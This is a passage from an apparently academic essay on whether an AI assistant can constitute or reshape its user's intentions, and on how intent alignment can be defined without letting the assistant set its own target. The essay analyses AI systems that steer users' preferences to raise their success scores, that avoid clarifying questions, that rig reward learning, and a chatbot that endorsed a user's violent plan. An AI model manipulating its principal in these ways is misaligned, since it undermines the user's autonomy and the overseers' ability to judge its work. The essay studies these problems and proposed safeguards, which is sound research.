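According to Davidson, Ines could learn to think about tables, while her twin would never have a thought, even though their bodies are identical. Without the machine, Ines would therefore have no intentions, and the machine would also help to determine what her most basic concepts were about. Many people will find it as hard to believe that Twin Ines has no thoughts as that Swampman has none. Montminy thinks it is enough that a creature *could* triangulate, so he could say that both children think. If so, even a machine that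 raised a child by itself would not constitute her thoughts in the way Davidson describes.

So these two strong claims are true only if Davidson was right that a thinker needs a second party, the machine can be one, and the child has no others. The last condition is hard to meet, because somebody has to feed and comfort a baby, and anyone who does this is already responding to her.

We would also struggle to learn much from such a case if it ever occurred. Suppose we doubted whether the machine understood anything, but the child grew up asking for juice and arguing about whose turn it was. A follower of Davidson could conclude from her success that the machine had understood her after all, while a critic could conclude that a child doesn't need a teacher who understands.

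A more realistic case is a child who has a family and also spends an hour a day with a chatbot. She learns "table" from her father and perhaps the names of forty dinosaurs from the chatbot. She intends to use those names as the chatbot does, so if she decides to draw a baryonyx, the chatbot has helped to fix what she intends to draw. She will defer much more often than an adult, because she has more words to learn. But she still doesn't intend something merely because the chatbot interprets her as intending it, any more than a child means whatever her teacher thinks she means.

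| Claim about the AI | After one minute | After one year | From early childhood, with no other company |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would have no intentions without it | False | False | True if Davidson is right and the AI is a full party |
| It fixes what her basic concepts are about | False | False | True on the same conditions |
| It supplies or sharpens particular concepts | True of some names | Also true of words she uses as it does | True of many more words |
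| Its verdict makes her intention what it is | False | False | False |

### Could the assistant be part of Ines's mind?

Triangulation concerns what gives a thought its content. A different theory, about where a person's mind ends, may give the assistant a larger role. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that things outside the body can be parts of a mind. One of their examples is the game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit. If a brain implant turned the shapes for them, we would call that part of their thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

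Clark and Chalmers' best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say he believed the museum was there even before he looked, just as other people believe things they aren't currently thinking about. Twin Otto has the same body and brain, but his notebook gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks there instead. In their view, he has a different belief from Otto.

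This differs from the externalism of Putnam, Burge and Davidson, which depends on a person's history. In their examples, twins with different thoughts still behave alike. Otto's notebook, by contrast, affects what he does now, and it can be part of his mind without understanding or responding to him. So if the assistant plays the same role for Ines, it could be part of her mind even if it could never be a partner in triangulation.

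Suppose Ines has agreed dozens of details with the assistant, including which mill should supply the rye, and no longer tries to remember them. If someone asks what she intends to do about rye next month, she opens the assistant's notes. On Clark and Chalmers' view, the notes might contain part of her intention. They even suggest that a waiter who remembers someone's favourite meals might hold some of that person's desires.

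They list four features that make Otto a clear case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can consult it easily, he automatically accepts what he finds there, and he consciously accepted it in the past. They are less sure that the past acceptance is essential. For Otto this hardly matters, because he wrote the entries himself. But an AI assistant may summarise and rewrite its notes. Suppose it changes "rye from Ashby Mill" to "rye from the cheapest mill" while Ines is asleep. If past acceptance isn't necessary, the assistant has changed what she intends. This seems a good reason to think that past acceptance is necessary, at least for intentions.

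*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes a similar problem for LLM-Otto, a man who uses a chatbot instead of a notebook. When he asks for his favourite places in New York, the chatbot's list includes a museum that doesn't exist, and he searches Manhattan for it. Osler says the error is in his remembering itself, because the chatbot is part of how he remembers. This reasonably describes what happens when he trusts the chatbot completely, but the museum was never one of his favourite places.

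Clark and Chalmers also require that a person automatically accept what a tool produces before it counts as part of their mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people who work with AI go wrong mainly by accepting its output without checking. Someone who uses a language model well therefore checks its output, so the model doesn't meet this standard. If Ines checks the notes against what she remembers agreeing, they are more like a colleague's minutes of a meeting. If she never checks them, there is a stronger case for counting them as part of her mind, but she is also less likely to notice when they are wrong.

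Clark applied his theory to generative AI in 2025. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that AI systems can in principle be components of a person's thinking, and that people need habits of "extended cognitive hygiene" to make sure these systems improve their thinking rather than degrade it. *The Library Theorem* (2026) describes him as holding that language models are *candidates* for this role, which is a much weaker claim than that anyone who often uses a chatbot has an extended mind. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) considered a related case, in which they gave a language model a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications so that it could answer questions about his work. They concluded that the system itself didn't count as an extended one, although it relied on the store.

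Even if the assistant's notes are part of Ines's mind, this doesn't explain why her intention is about suppliers. Otto's entry is about 53rd Street because he wrote it in a language he had learned from other people. Ines's notes can likewise contain an intention whose content was fixed elsewhere. Unlike triangulation, the extended mind theory allows a present-day assistant to hold part of an adult's intention. But it works best for details she has already decided, and the difficult question is how she came to have a plan about suppliers at all.

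### The pencil and the oven

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the best-known critics of the extended mind, begin *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that an object doesn't become part of a thinking process just by interacting closely with a thinker. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they add that supporters of the extended mind pay too little attention to what makes a process count as thinking.

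An oven affects a loaf throughout the baking, and the baker turns the oven down when the crust darkens too fast, but the oven isn't part of the loaf. The objection is that the assistant and Ines may similarly have affected each other for eighteen months without the assistant being part of the resulting intention.

Clark answers, in a passage quoted in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), that it makes almost no sense to ask whether a pencil is "cognitive" by itself, any more than whether a neuron is. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) he concludes that the objection doesn't undermine the extended mind. He is right that the joke is unfair, since nobody claims that Otto's notebook has beliefs. Clark and Chalmers also argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so they didn't rely on close interaction alone. But Clark's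 answer doesn't settle which outside objects belong to the whole system, so anyone who wants to include an assistant still has to say what it does that would count as part of intending.

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, tries to say this for AI. He argues that a system goes from modelling a person's thinking to being part of it when it meets three conditions:

- The person and the system have adapted to each other over a sustained period, for which he proposes a minimum of six months.
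- The system can do what the person's own thinking does, including in new situations.
- Changes to the system affect this particular person's thinking, and not just that of users in general.

Ines's assistant could come close to meeting all three. But the last condition is a test of influence. Zhao expresses it as a formula:

P(*H*ₜ₊₁ | do(*A*ₜ := *a*′)) ≠ P(*H*ₜ₊₁)

Here *A* is the state of the AI, *H* is the state of the human, and "do" means that an experimenter sets the AI's state to *a*′. The formula holds if intervening on the AI now changes the probabilities of the human's next state. A talkative neighbour or a dose of radiation also meets this condition. Adding the other conditions makes the system a better match for the person, but a husband who has adapted to his wife for thirty years and can always predict what she will order is also a close match, and he isn't part of her appetite.

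Zhao considers the objection that a perfect model of the weather isn't weather. He replies that a weather model sits outside the atmosphere, whereas an AI system in constant contact with its user is inside the process it models. He then challenges critics to name an observable property that a system meeting his conditions lacks. He asks too much of them, because a surgeon could make a mark exactly like a mosquito bite, and we could tell the two apart only by knowing their history. Zhao accepts that the available findings may show only that people anchor on what an AI suggests or lose skills by relying on it. He also says that readers who reject functionalism, the view that a mental process is whatever plays a certain causal role, will reject his theory.

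Other philosophers look for constitution in smaller exchanges. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) imagine a speaker who finds the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't think of the word to criticise his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think AI increasingly makes such suggestions as people write. They call it "midtention" when these suggestions become "constitutive" of what someone intentionally creates, while that person keeps some sense of being the author. They develop the idea from an earlier article by Barandiaran and Almendros.

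Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo class exchanging whole messages with ChatGPT as conversation, which is less closely integrated than the cases their theory covers. So most of what Ines does with her assistant falls outside the theory, though it might cover the letter to the dairy if the assistant completed her sentences as she typed. Even then, the assistant's words would be part of the letter, but it doesn't follow that they would be part of what she intended to tell the dairy.

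Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's own restaurant example is less clear. A diner hesitates over the wine, and a pair of AI glasses whispers the name of a white wine whose producer has paid for the promotion. They ask whether this is the wine the diner "really wanted". The diner might have chosen it from the list, but might equally have chosen one of two others. In the twin test, a diner who heard the same name through a fault in the glasses would order the same wine, so the whisper settled the order only by influencing the diner. The diner would still have good reason to object to a paid suggestion that seemed like their own idea.

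For some purposes we don't need to decide between constitution and influence. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that if someone does their thinking with a system, a company that disrupts it owes them a justification, even if the system only supports their thinking. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether Ines's intention can serve as an independent standard for judging what her assistant did.

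### Learning to fit an interpretation

The idea of the extended mind can explain how an assistant stores Ines's plans, but not how its interpretation of her could become true. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki explain this better. They argue that people both interpret each other to find out what others think and shape each other into people who are easier to interpret, a process called mindshaping.

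Suppose a father tells his daughter, "You want to share that with your brother, don't you?" She may have had no such wish. But she learns what a person who wanted to share would do, and her father praises her when she does it. After enough of this she may really want to share. Adults face similar pressures. Once Ines has told the dairy that she intends to buy from nearby suppliers, the dairy makes plans, and somebody will ask why if she goes back to the wholesaler. This gives her a reason to behave as people expect.

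In triangulation, a teacher's opinion of what the learner means has no authority, and Davidson doesn't say how it might gain any. Through mindshaping, an interpretation that was false or premature can become true later. Mindshaping also doesn't require the interpreter to share any objects with the person, so a text-only assistant could do it.

*Interpretive Authority* describes something close to mindshaping by AI, although it is mainly about how people understand their emotions. It argues that a conversational system can, without saying anything false, repeat and refine one interpretation of a person's experience until alternatives become harder to consider. Other people tend to hesitate or disagree, which helps keep the question open. The essay doesn't measure this effect, but it describes a plausible risk for someone like Ines. She might have kept wondering what "keep it local" meant if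 her old friend had been helping her instead.

Osler thinks chatbots are especially powerful here because people use them as tools and also treat them rather like other people. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had psychosis and believed he was an assassin from *Star Wars*. In the weeks before, he had discussed his plan with Sarai, a Replika companion chatbot. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and, when he thought of acting early, told him it was still viable. Osler argues that his delusional thinking was spread across him and the chatbot, and that they built up his beliefs together.

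This is a persuasive account of how the plan survived. A friend would probably have been alarmed, and a diary would not have replied. But Chail brought the delusion and the plan to the chatbot, and the plan would have had the same target even if the same replies had reached his phone by accident. Osler needn't disagree, because she treats the spread of thinking across people and tools as a matter of degree. Her claim is mainly about the process that produced and sustained his beliefs, and a process can involve two parties even when the resulting intention belongs to only one.

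Mindshaping gives much the same result in the twin test. If the assistant tells Ines that she seems to care most about where her supplies come from, the broken program prints the same sentence for her twin, and both women may start to live up to it. Someone might object that intending something partly consists in being answerable to others for doing it, and that nobody can be answerable to random text. But both twins are answerable to a dairy and a mill, and would have to explain themselves if they changed their minds.

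So mindshaping is a form of influence, but it can remove the evidence of its own effect. Suppose the assistant guesses in the first week that Ines cares about suppliers, when she hasn't decided anything, and she gradually comes to care about them. Anyone who compares the guess with her behaviour eighteen months later will conclude that it was correct. They would need a record of her views that first week to know that it wasn't correct at the time.

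## Can intent alignment be defined without letting the AI set its own target?

A record from the first week could show that the assistant had guessed wrong about Ines, but we couldn't determine from it which of her intentions the assistant should have served. A system that is supposed to try to do what its principal intends may be able to meet that standard by changing the principal's intentions.

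### Two kinds of dependence

A person's intention can depend on an AI for its *origin*, meaning she wouldn't have had quite that intention without the AI's involvement. An AI can also have *control of the target*, meaning its own conduct determines what counts as success. Only control of the target makes the definition of intent alignment fail.

Suppose Ines decided to buy only flour made from wheat grown nearby after the assistant pointed out that a nearby mill might use foreign wheat. She has this intention partly because of the assistant. But when the assistant later orders flour, the order either meets her requirement or doesn't, and placing the order doesn't change what she requires. Similarly, a secretary can give his employer an idea on Monday and carry it out badly on Friday.

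If an assistant helps to form a person's intention and we then judge that help by the intention it produced, the assistant controls its own target. We can't use Ines's new requirement to judge whether the assistant was right to mention the wheat. If it had said nothing, she would have kept her old intention, and saying nothing would have seemed fine by that standard. This would be easy to deal with if the assistant first helped her form a plan and then carried it out, but over the eighteen months, most of its work on her existing plans also shaped her later ones. Developers who reward an assistant for how satisfied its users are at the end reward it both for carrying out users' plans and for shaping them.

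It matters little whether the assistant constitutes Ines's intention or only influences it, because persuasion is enough to give it control of the target. The assistant would always have control if its verdict could make it true that she intends something, but of the four claims about constitution, that one was false in every case. Constitution can also be harmless. When the assistant called five mills "the ring" and Ines adopted the name, it helped to fix what she meant, but it couldn't then fill an order for flour from the ring by buying from other mills. If she had agreed to mean by "local" whatever the assistant currently meant by it, the assistant could make any order local by using the word more loosely.

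Christiano's definition requires only that the system *try* to do what H wants, but the system could still do this by changing what H wants. An assistant trying to bring H whatever fruit H wants can go out for oranges, or it can talk H into wanting the apples already in the kitchen. If H has a settled wish for oranges, we can rightly object that the assistant is ignoring it. But in her first week, Ines may not have had a settled plan for the assistant to ignore.

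### What steering is worth

Suppose the assistant succeeds 60 per cent of the time if Ines wants A (staying a one-neighbourhood shop) and 95 per cent of the time if she wants B (buying from nearby suppliers). She is equally likely to settle on either if left alone, but settles on B 90 per cent of the time if the assistant steers her. Either way, the assistant then pursues the plan she has settled on. For simplicity, assume that carrying out one plan is worth nothing to someone who wants the other.

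| | Steering | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by her final intention | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915 | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.775 |
| Scored by what she would have intended unsteered | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4575 | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.775 |

If we score by her final intention, steering scores 0.14 higher, although the assistant is no better at either plan. Developers who tested two versions and kept the one whose users more often got what they wanted would keep the version that steers, even if nobody wanted it to steer.

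If we score by what she would have intended unsteered, a steered success counts only when her steered intention matches that one. The extra 0.5 in the steering sum is the chance of a match. Using this figure treats the steered and unsteered outcomes as independent, which is probably unrealistic, because steering would mostly affect people who would otherwise have chosen A. If everyone who would have chosen B still does, steering scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.535. This is the highest score steering can get, so neutrality is better on this measure however the two outcomes are related.

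### Keeping the target out of the system's reach

AI researchers have studied the same problem in systems that act on a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, while still learning it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one of their parents whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so a child who wants to be a banker can expect a reward of 10, while one who wants to be a doctor can expect 1.

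They call a learning process *unriggable* if the learner's actions don't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on what the world is like, so that the learner can discover it but not affect it. In symbols, there must be probabilities P(*R* | *μ*) such that

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) P(*μ* | *h*)

Here *R* is a reward function, *h* is everything the learner has done and observed, and the sum is over the possible worlds *μ*. The learner's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in.

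If the parents are certain to agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the learning is unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence it, because the parents may disagree, and then the choice of parent decides the career. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can rig the result. The child will then ask the mother even if doing so loses a point in either career, because becoming a banker would still score 9, while becoming a doctor would score 1.

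Ines's assistant can rig the result too, since steering raises the chance of B from 0.5 to 0.9. Requiring its conduct to be unriggable wouldn't be enough. If it steered everyone who would have chosen A towards B, and vice versa, the chance of B would still be 0.5. The assistant would still score 0.775 when judged by people's final intentions, but 0 when judged by what they would have intended without it.

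One result from simulations by Armstrong and colleagues is relevant to Christiano's expectation that an aligned system will try to clear up its doubts. Both parents would have said "doctor", but the simulated child learned not to ask. Until it asked, it counted each career as half right, so it pursued the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. Similarly, an assistant that benefits from leaving Ines's plan vague has a reason not to ask her what she means.

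An uninfluenceable process avoids this, but its designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. If Ines can correct her assistant's goal at any time, for example, the assistant may be able to influence her corrections.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose state of mind, *θ*, determines how they evaluate outcomes. The system's actions can alter *θ*. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, rating it −100, but it would turn him into someone who rates each further exposure +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his evaluations at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would want the system never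 to do this, while the converted Bob would want it always to.

The mathematics doesn't settle which version of Bob the system should listen to. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a change that most of us would welcome. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one requires the system to do at least as well as doing nothing, as the person would judge it from every state of mind they could reach. Bob's system can meet this requirement only by doing nothing.

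Another approach is to remove the system's incentive to change the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world, such as a user's preferences, "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be like. A system has an incentive to control something if there is a causal path from its action, through that thing, to its reward. They therefore train it as if the delicate part had developed as it would have by default, so the system is rewarded only for effects that don't pass through that part. Ines's assistant would be rewarded for finding a better mill, but not for making her easier to please.

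This removes the incentive to steer, but the AI may still steer without one. In a simulation of a system that recommends articles, Farquhar and colleagues assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. Their training method slowed the change in users' preferences, but even random recommendations caused some change. The method is safe only if unmotivated influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this condition to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be similarly robust. A half-formed plan for a bakery probably isn't. An assistant that compares mills only because Ines asked it to may still make her think of her business mainly in terms of suppliers.

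*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that limits how far ahead this incentive extends by rewarding each action for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. It proves that the system has an incentive to control the state that immediately follows its action but not later states, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control them all. An assistant trained this way would gain nothing in the first month by making Ines easier to satisfy in the eighteenth. But if Ines herself gave the approval, the assistant could still gain by changing her mind within a single reply.

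In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limiting that influence. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, and restrict how fast and how far the two can diverge. Relative to a neutral baseline, steering raises the chance that Ines chooses B by 0.4, so a limit of 0.1 would rule it out. But the assistant that exchanged everyone's plans would pass, because the test compares expected preferences and the exchange wouldn't change the average. Kanwal and Tran leave open how large the limit should be and which baseline to use.

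### The intention before the assistant arrived

The simplest way to stop the assistant from setting its own target is to tell it to pursue whatever Ines intended before their first conversation. This can be what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. She might well want it to follow her earlier request.

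If Ines had no settled plan in her first week, though, this definition gives the assistant nothing to pursue. If she did have one, it stops her from changing her mind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this risk. At each step, the assistant's record of the user's values moves a fraction *λ* of the way towards her present values, while its influence pulls her values a fraction *α* of the way back towards the record. She also moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that would suit her circumstances, which change at a steady speed *v*. If we leave out chance and other people's influence, it follows from their equations that her values eventually lag behind her circumstances by

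(*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

Without the assistant, the lag is *v*/*w*. With *α* = 0.3 and *λ* = 0.1, it is four times as large. If the assistant never updates its record, *λ* is 0 and she keeps falling further behind. The model assumes that some set of values suits her circumstances best, which is debatable, and it is offered as a way of exploring possibilities rather than as evidence about real users. But it explains why an assistant faithful to someone's old intentions isn't neutral.

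Even a fixed target doesn't remove every reason for an AI to influence someone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

An old intention may also not cover situations the assistant creates. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will fail to fit some of these situations, because an AI system's own operation can change what the statement's words mean in practice. In her first week, Ines might have thought of buying locally as phoning a dairy. It isn't clear whether her original intention covers having the assistant manage orders from forty farms at once.

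### A history without the assistant

We could instead ask what Ines would intend now if she had never had the assistant. She could then change her mind, as long as she would have done so without the assistant. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If we tell a system to pursue the goal that somebody will put in an envelope in an hour, it can write the message itself. If we tell it to pursue the goal that somebody *would* have put there if we had never switched the system on, writing its own message is useless, because doing so wouldn't reveal what that person would have written.

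Under this definition, neutrality scores higher than steering in the bakery case, 0.775 to 0.4575, but only if we know what Ines would have intended. Suppose we know only that she was equally likely to have intended either plan. One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues discuss weights each way of evaluating an outcome by how likely the person would have been to hold it without the system. Each success would then count for half, whichever plan it served. Neutrality would score 0.5 × 0.775 = 0.3875 and steering 0.5 × 0.915 = 0.4575, so steering would again be better. Ignoring Ines and always pursuing B would score highest, at 0.475.

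The formal definition that Farquhar and colleagues use avoids this by keeping chance events the same in both histories. But they acknowledge that experiments can't identify the effects it requires beyond a single time step. Developers could learn from other bakers how often people like Ines choose B, but that frequency doesn't identify the effects the definition requires.

A history without the assistant substitutes other people's influence for the assistant's, because Ines would still have talked to somebody during the eighteen months. Her old friend might have encouraged A, the miller might have encouraged B, and the wholesaler's salesman might have persuaded her to sign a long contract with him. In the model that Tomašev and colleagues use, setting the AI's influence to zero leaves the influence of the user's neighbours unchanged. Davidson would go further, since he thought that nobody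 could have thoughts that owed nothing to other people.

This doesn't matter for preventing the assistant from setting its own target, which requires only that the other history be free of the assistant's influence. The friend may be biased towards A, but the assistant can't exploit her bias in a history in which it doesn't exist.

But it matters a great deal if we want to know which intention the assistant should serve. If the salesman would have talked Ines into a bad contract, the assistant shouldn't arrange one for her now. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the context, and that in education it might be a human tutor. This is sensible, but somebody has to choose the baseline. In Ines's case, choosing between the friend and the miller would nearly amount to choosing between A and B.

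The comparison also becomes harder as more people use AI. If the friend gets her ideas from the same model, removing Ines's assistant leaves some of the model's influence in place. Removing the model from everyone's life would mean imagining a different society. Some of Ines's present intentions might also have no counterpart in the other history. If nobody there had told her that a nearby mill can grind foreign wheat, she might have had no view about whether such flour was acceptable.

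### What independent interpreters agree on

We could consult other interlocutors instead of imagining them. Suppose Ines's friend, her accountant, the miller and another company's AI system each study what she has said and done, and the assistant pursues only what they all take her to intend. They needn't use the same words, as long as their descriptions convert into each other as Celsius converts into Fahrenheit. This would stop the assistant from relying on a private theory of what she really wants, which OpenAI's Model Spec warns against.

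But it wouldn't prevent steering. Once the assistant has steered Ines to B, she intends B, and competent interpreters will agree that she does. Steering then scores 0.915, the same as when it is scored by her final intention. Interpreters who met her in the first week would have disagreed with each other or, better, agreed that she was undecided. Agreement among interpreters is good evidence that the assistant hasn't misunderstood her, but not that it left her to make up her own mind.

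Making the interpreters independent is also hard. If they all read Ines's conversations with the assistant, they all rely on evidence that the assistant helped to produce. Two AI systems might have learned from much the same text and so share a tendency to associate "local" with suppliers. Including people who know her from elsewhere would help.

Ines would still have to be one of the interpreters. Fergestad points out that when someone can explain her own action, people discussing it can't ignore her explanation, which matters more than what they say among themselves. If the others all thought she intended B and she denied it, we would normally believe her. The definition then depends largely on what she says, which the assistant may have influenced. Consulting several outsiders would also be slow, and she would have to show them her business plans. It might be worth doing before she signs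 a lease, but not before a routine purchase such as butter.

### An acceptable way of forming an intention

None of these definitions depends on *how* the assistant influenced Ines. Suppose it had told her plainly that it would probably succeed with B and would struggle with A. This is a good reason to prefer B, and perhaps 90 per cent of people in her position would choose B because of it. The score of 0.915 would then represent a real benefit, and scoring by what she would have intended otherwise would penalise the assistant for telling her something useful. But the assistant might instead have reached the same 90 per cent by talking constantly about mills and never mentioning the alternative. The numbers would be identical, so we can distinguish the two cases only by looking at how the assistant influenced her.

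*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) observes that many outside influences leave a person's autonomy intact. If you wonder whether it is raining and then see the rain, nobody has manipulated you. The paper contrasts rhetoric, which tries to win an audience over for a given purpose, with Socratic philosophical inquiry, which it considers the only general model so far of systematically changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. This seems too narrow, since a week's work in a mill could also change Ines's mind in an acceptable way. But the contrast suggests testing whether the assistant would have raised the same points if A had been the plan it was better at. If it would have talked about neighbourhoods instead of mills, it was choosing its points to favour whichever plan it was better at.

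Sharma and colleagues gave Claude more specific criteria for rating conversations. Under these criteria, an AI doesn't distort a user's values if it corrects a factual mistake and her values change naturally as a result, or if she considers the AI's view but reaches her own conclusion. These are good criteria, although raters may not be able to tell from a transcript whether a conclusion was the user's own.

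The requirements should probably be stricter where the influence is greater. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power an AI system has over people's preferences, the stronger the need for disclosure, for ways to contest and reverse its influence, and for people to endorse the result on reflection. A lease is hard to reverse, so well before Ines signs hers, the assistant would need to disclose that it is better at B. Endorsement alone isn't enough, because Kanwal and Tran assess it from the person's state of mind at the end of the period, and by then a steered Ines may sincerely approve of what happened.

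In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose giving up preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change or conflict. They propose instead that an AI assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant and, more generally, that each AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on.

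We already judge some people in this way. An accountant who recommends only the schemes he finds easiest to file is a bad accountant, however pleased his clients are. The standard existed before the client arrived, so he can't meet it by changing what she wants. The same would be true of Ines's assistant. AI systems might influence the people who negotiate the standards, but changing a public standard would be much harder for one assistant than changing an undecided baker's mind.

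A drawback of role standards is that somebody other than Ines partly decides how her assistant should behave. She might prefer an assistant that pushes her towards whatever it does best, which the agreed standard might forbid. Role standards also don't determine which flour the assistant should order. A plausible compromise is to judge the assistant by her intentions when it carries out her plans, and by the standards of its role when it helps her form them. This keeps most of Christiano's definition and prevents the assistant from controlling the target, because we no longer use her intention to judge the conduct that produced it.

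### A target that both parties help to set

Another option is to accept that the assistant helps to set the target. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that a relationship with an AI system shapes both what a person wants and how she judges the system's performance, so the target of alignment keeps moving. On a relational definition, Ines's assistant would be aligned if it did its part in working out with her what she wants. This may be the most accurate description of what happened during the eighteen months. But an assistant that steered her to B also worked out with her what she wants, so without a further condition this definition allows it the control we were trying to avoid.

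Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, to suggest what such a condition might be. He mainly argues that a general principle such as "be helpful" doesn't determine how it should be applied. He cites research by Buyl and colleagues, who found that in a large share of the examples used to train models on human preferences, the stated principles either conflict or don't favour any answer. Whoever labels these examples has to use their own judgment. In a conversation, each answer also affects how both parties understand what comes next, so applying a principle is an ongoing dialogue.

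Razeghi writes about principles that developers set down, not one person's plans, but "keep it local" has the same problem. It doesn't settle what to do about flour or leases until somebody applies it to them. He doesn't conclude that any application is as good as another. We accept judges' discretion because they have to give reasons that others can review, and he wants AI systems or the people who train them to keep similar records. Ines's assistant might note in the first week that it was taking "local" to be about suppliers, and that she hadn't confirmed this.

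His account also implies that, to detect steering, developers would have to examine conversations that the assistant itself produces. Developers often test a model by having it evaluate replies that somebody else wrote, but this can't reveal how often the model would ask a question unprompted, or how its early replies would affect a long conversation. An assistant might prefer the more balanced reply in every such test and still bring up mills in every conversation it conducts.

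*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), which refers to Razeghi's argument, reserves understanding for human interpreters and treats language models as instruments that they use. It also requires that people be able to trace each interpretation to its sources and that the process not hide disagreements. Under this approach, the assistant could suggest that "local" was about suppliers, but Ines would have to decide whether to accept the suggestion.

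Records and a right of refusal wouldn't stop the assistant from influencing her. She might never read its notes, and it would choose what went into them, so the original conversations would have to remain available too. But if it had asked her about suppliers before it cancelled the wholesaler's order, she could have said no without needing to find new flour by the morning.
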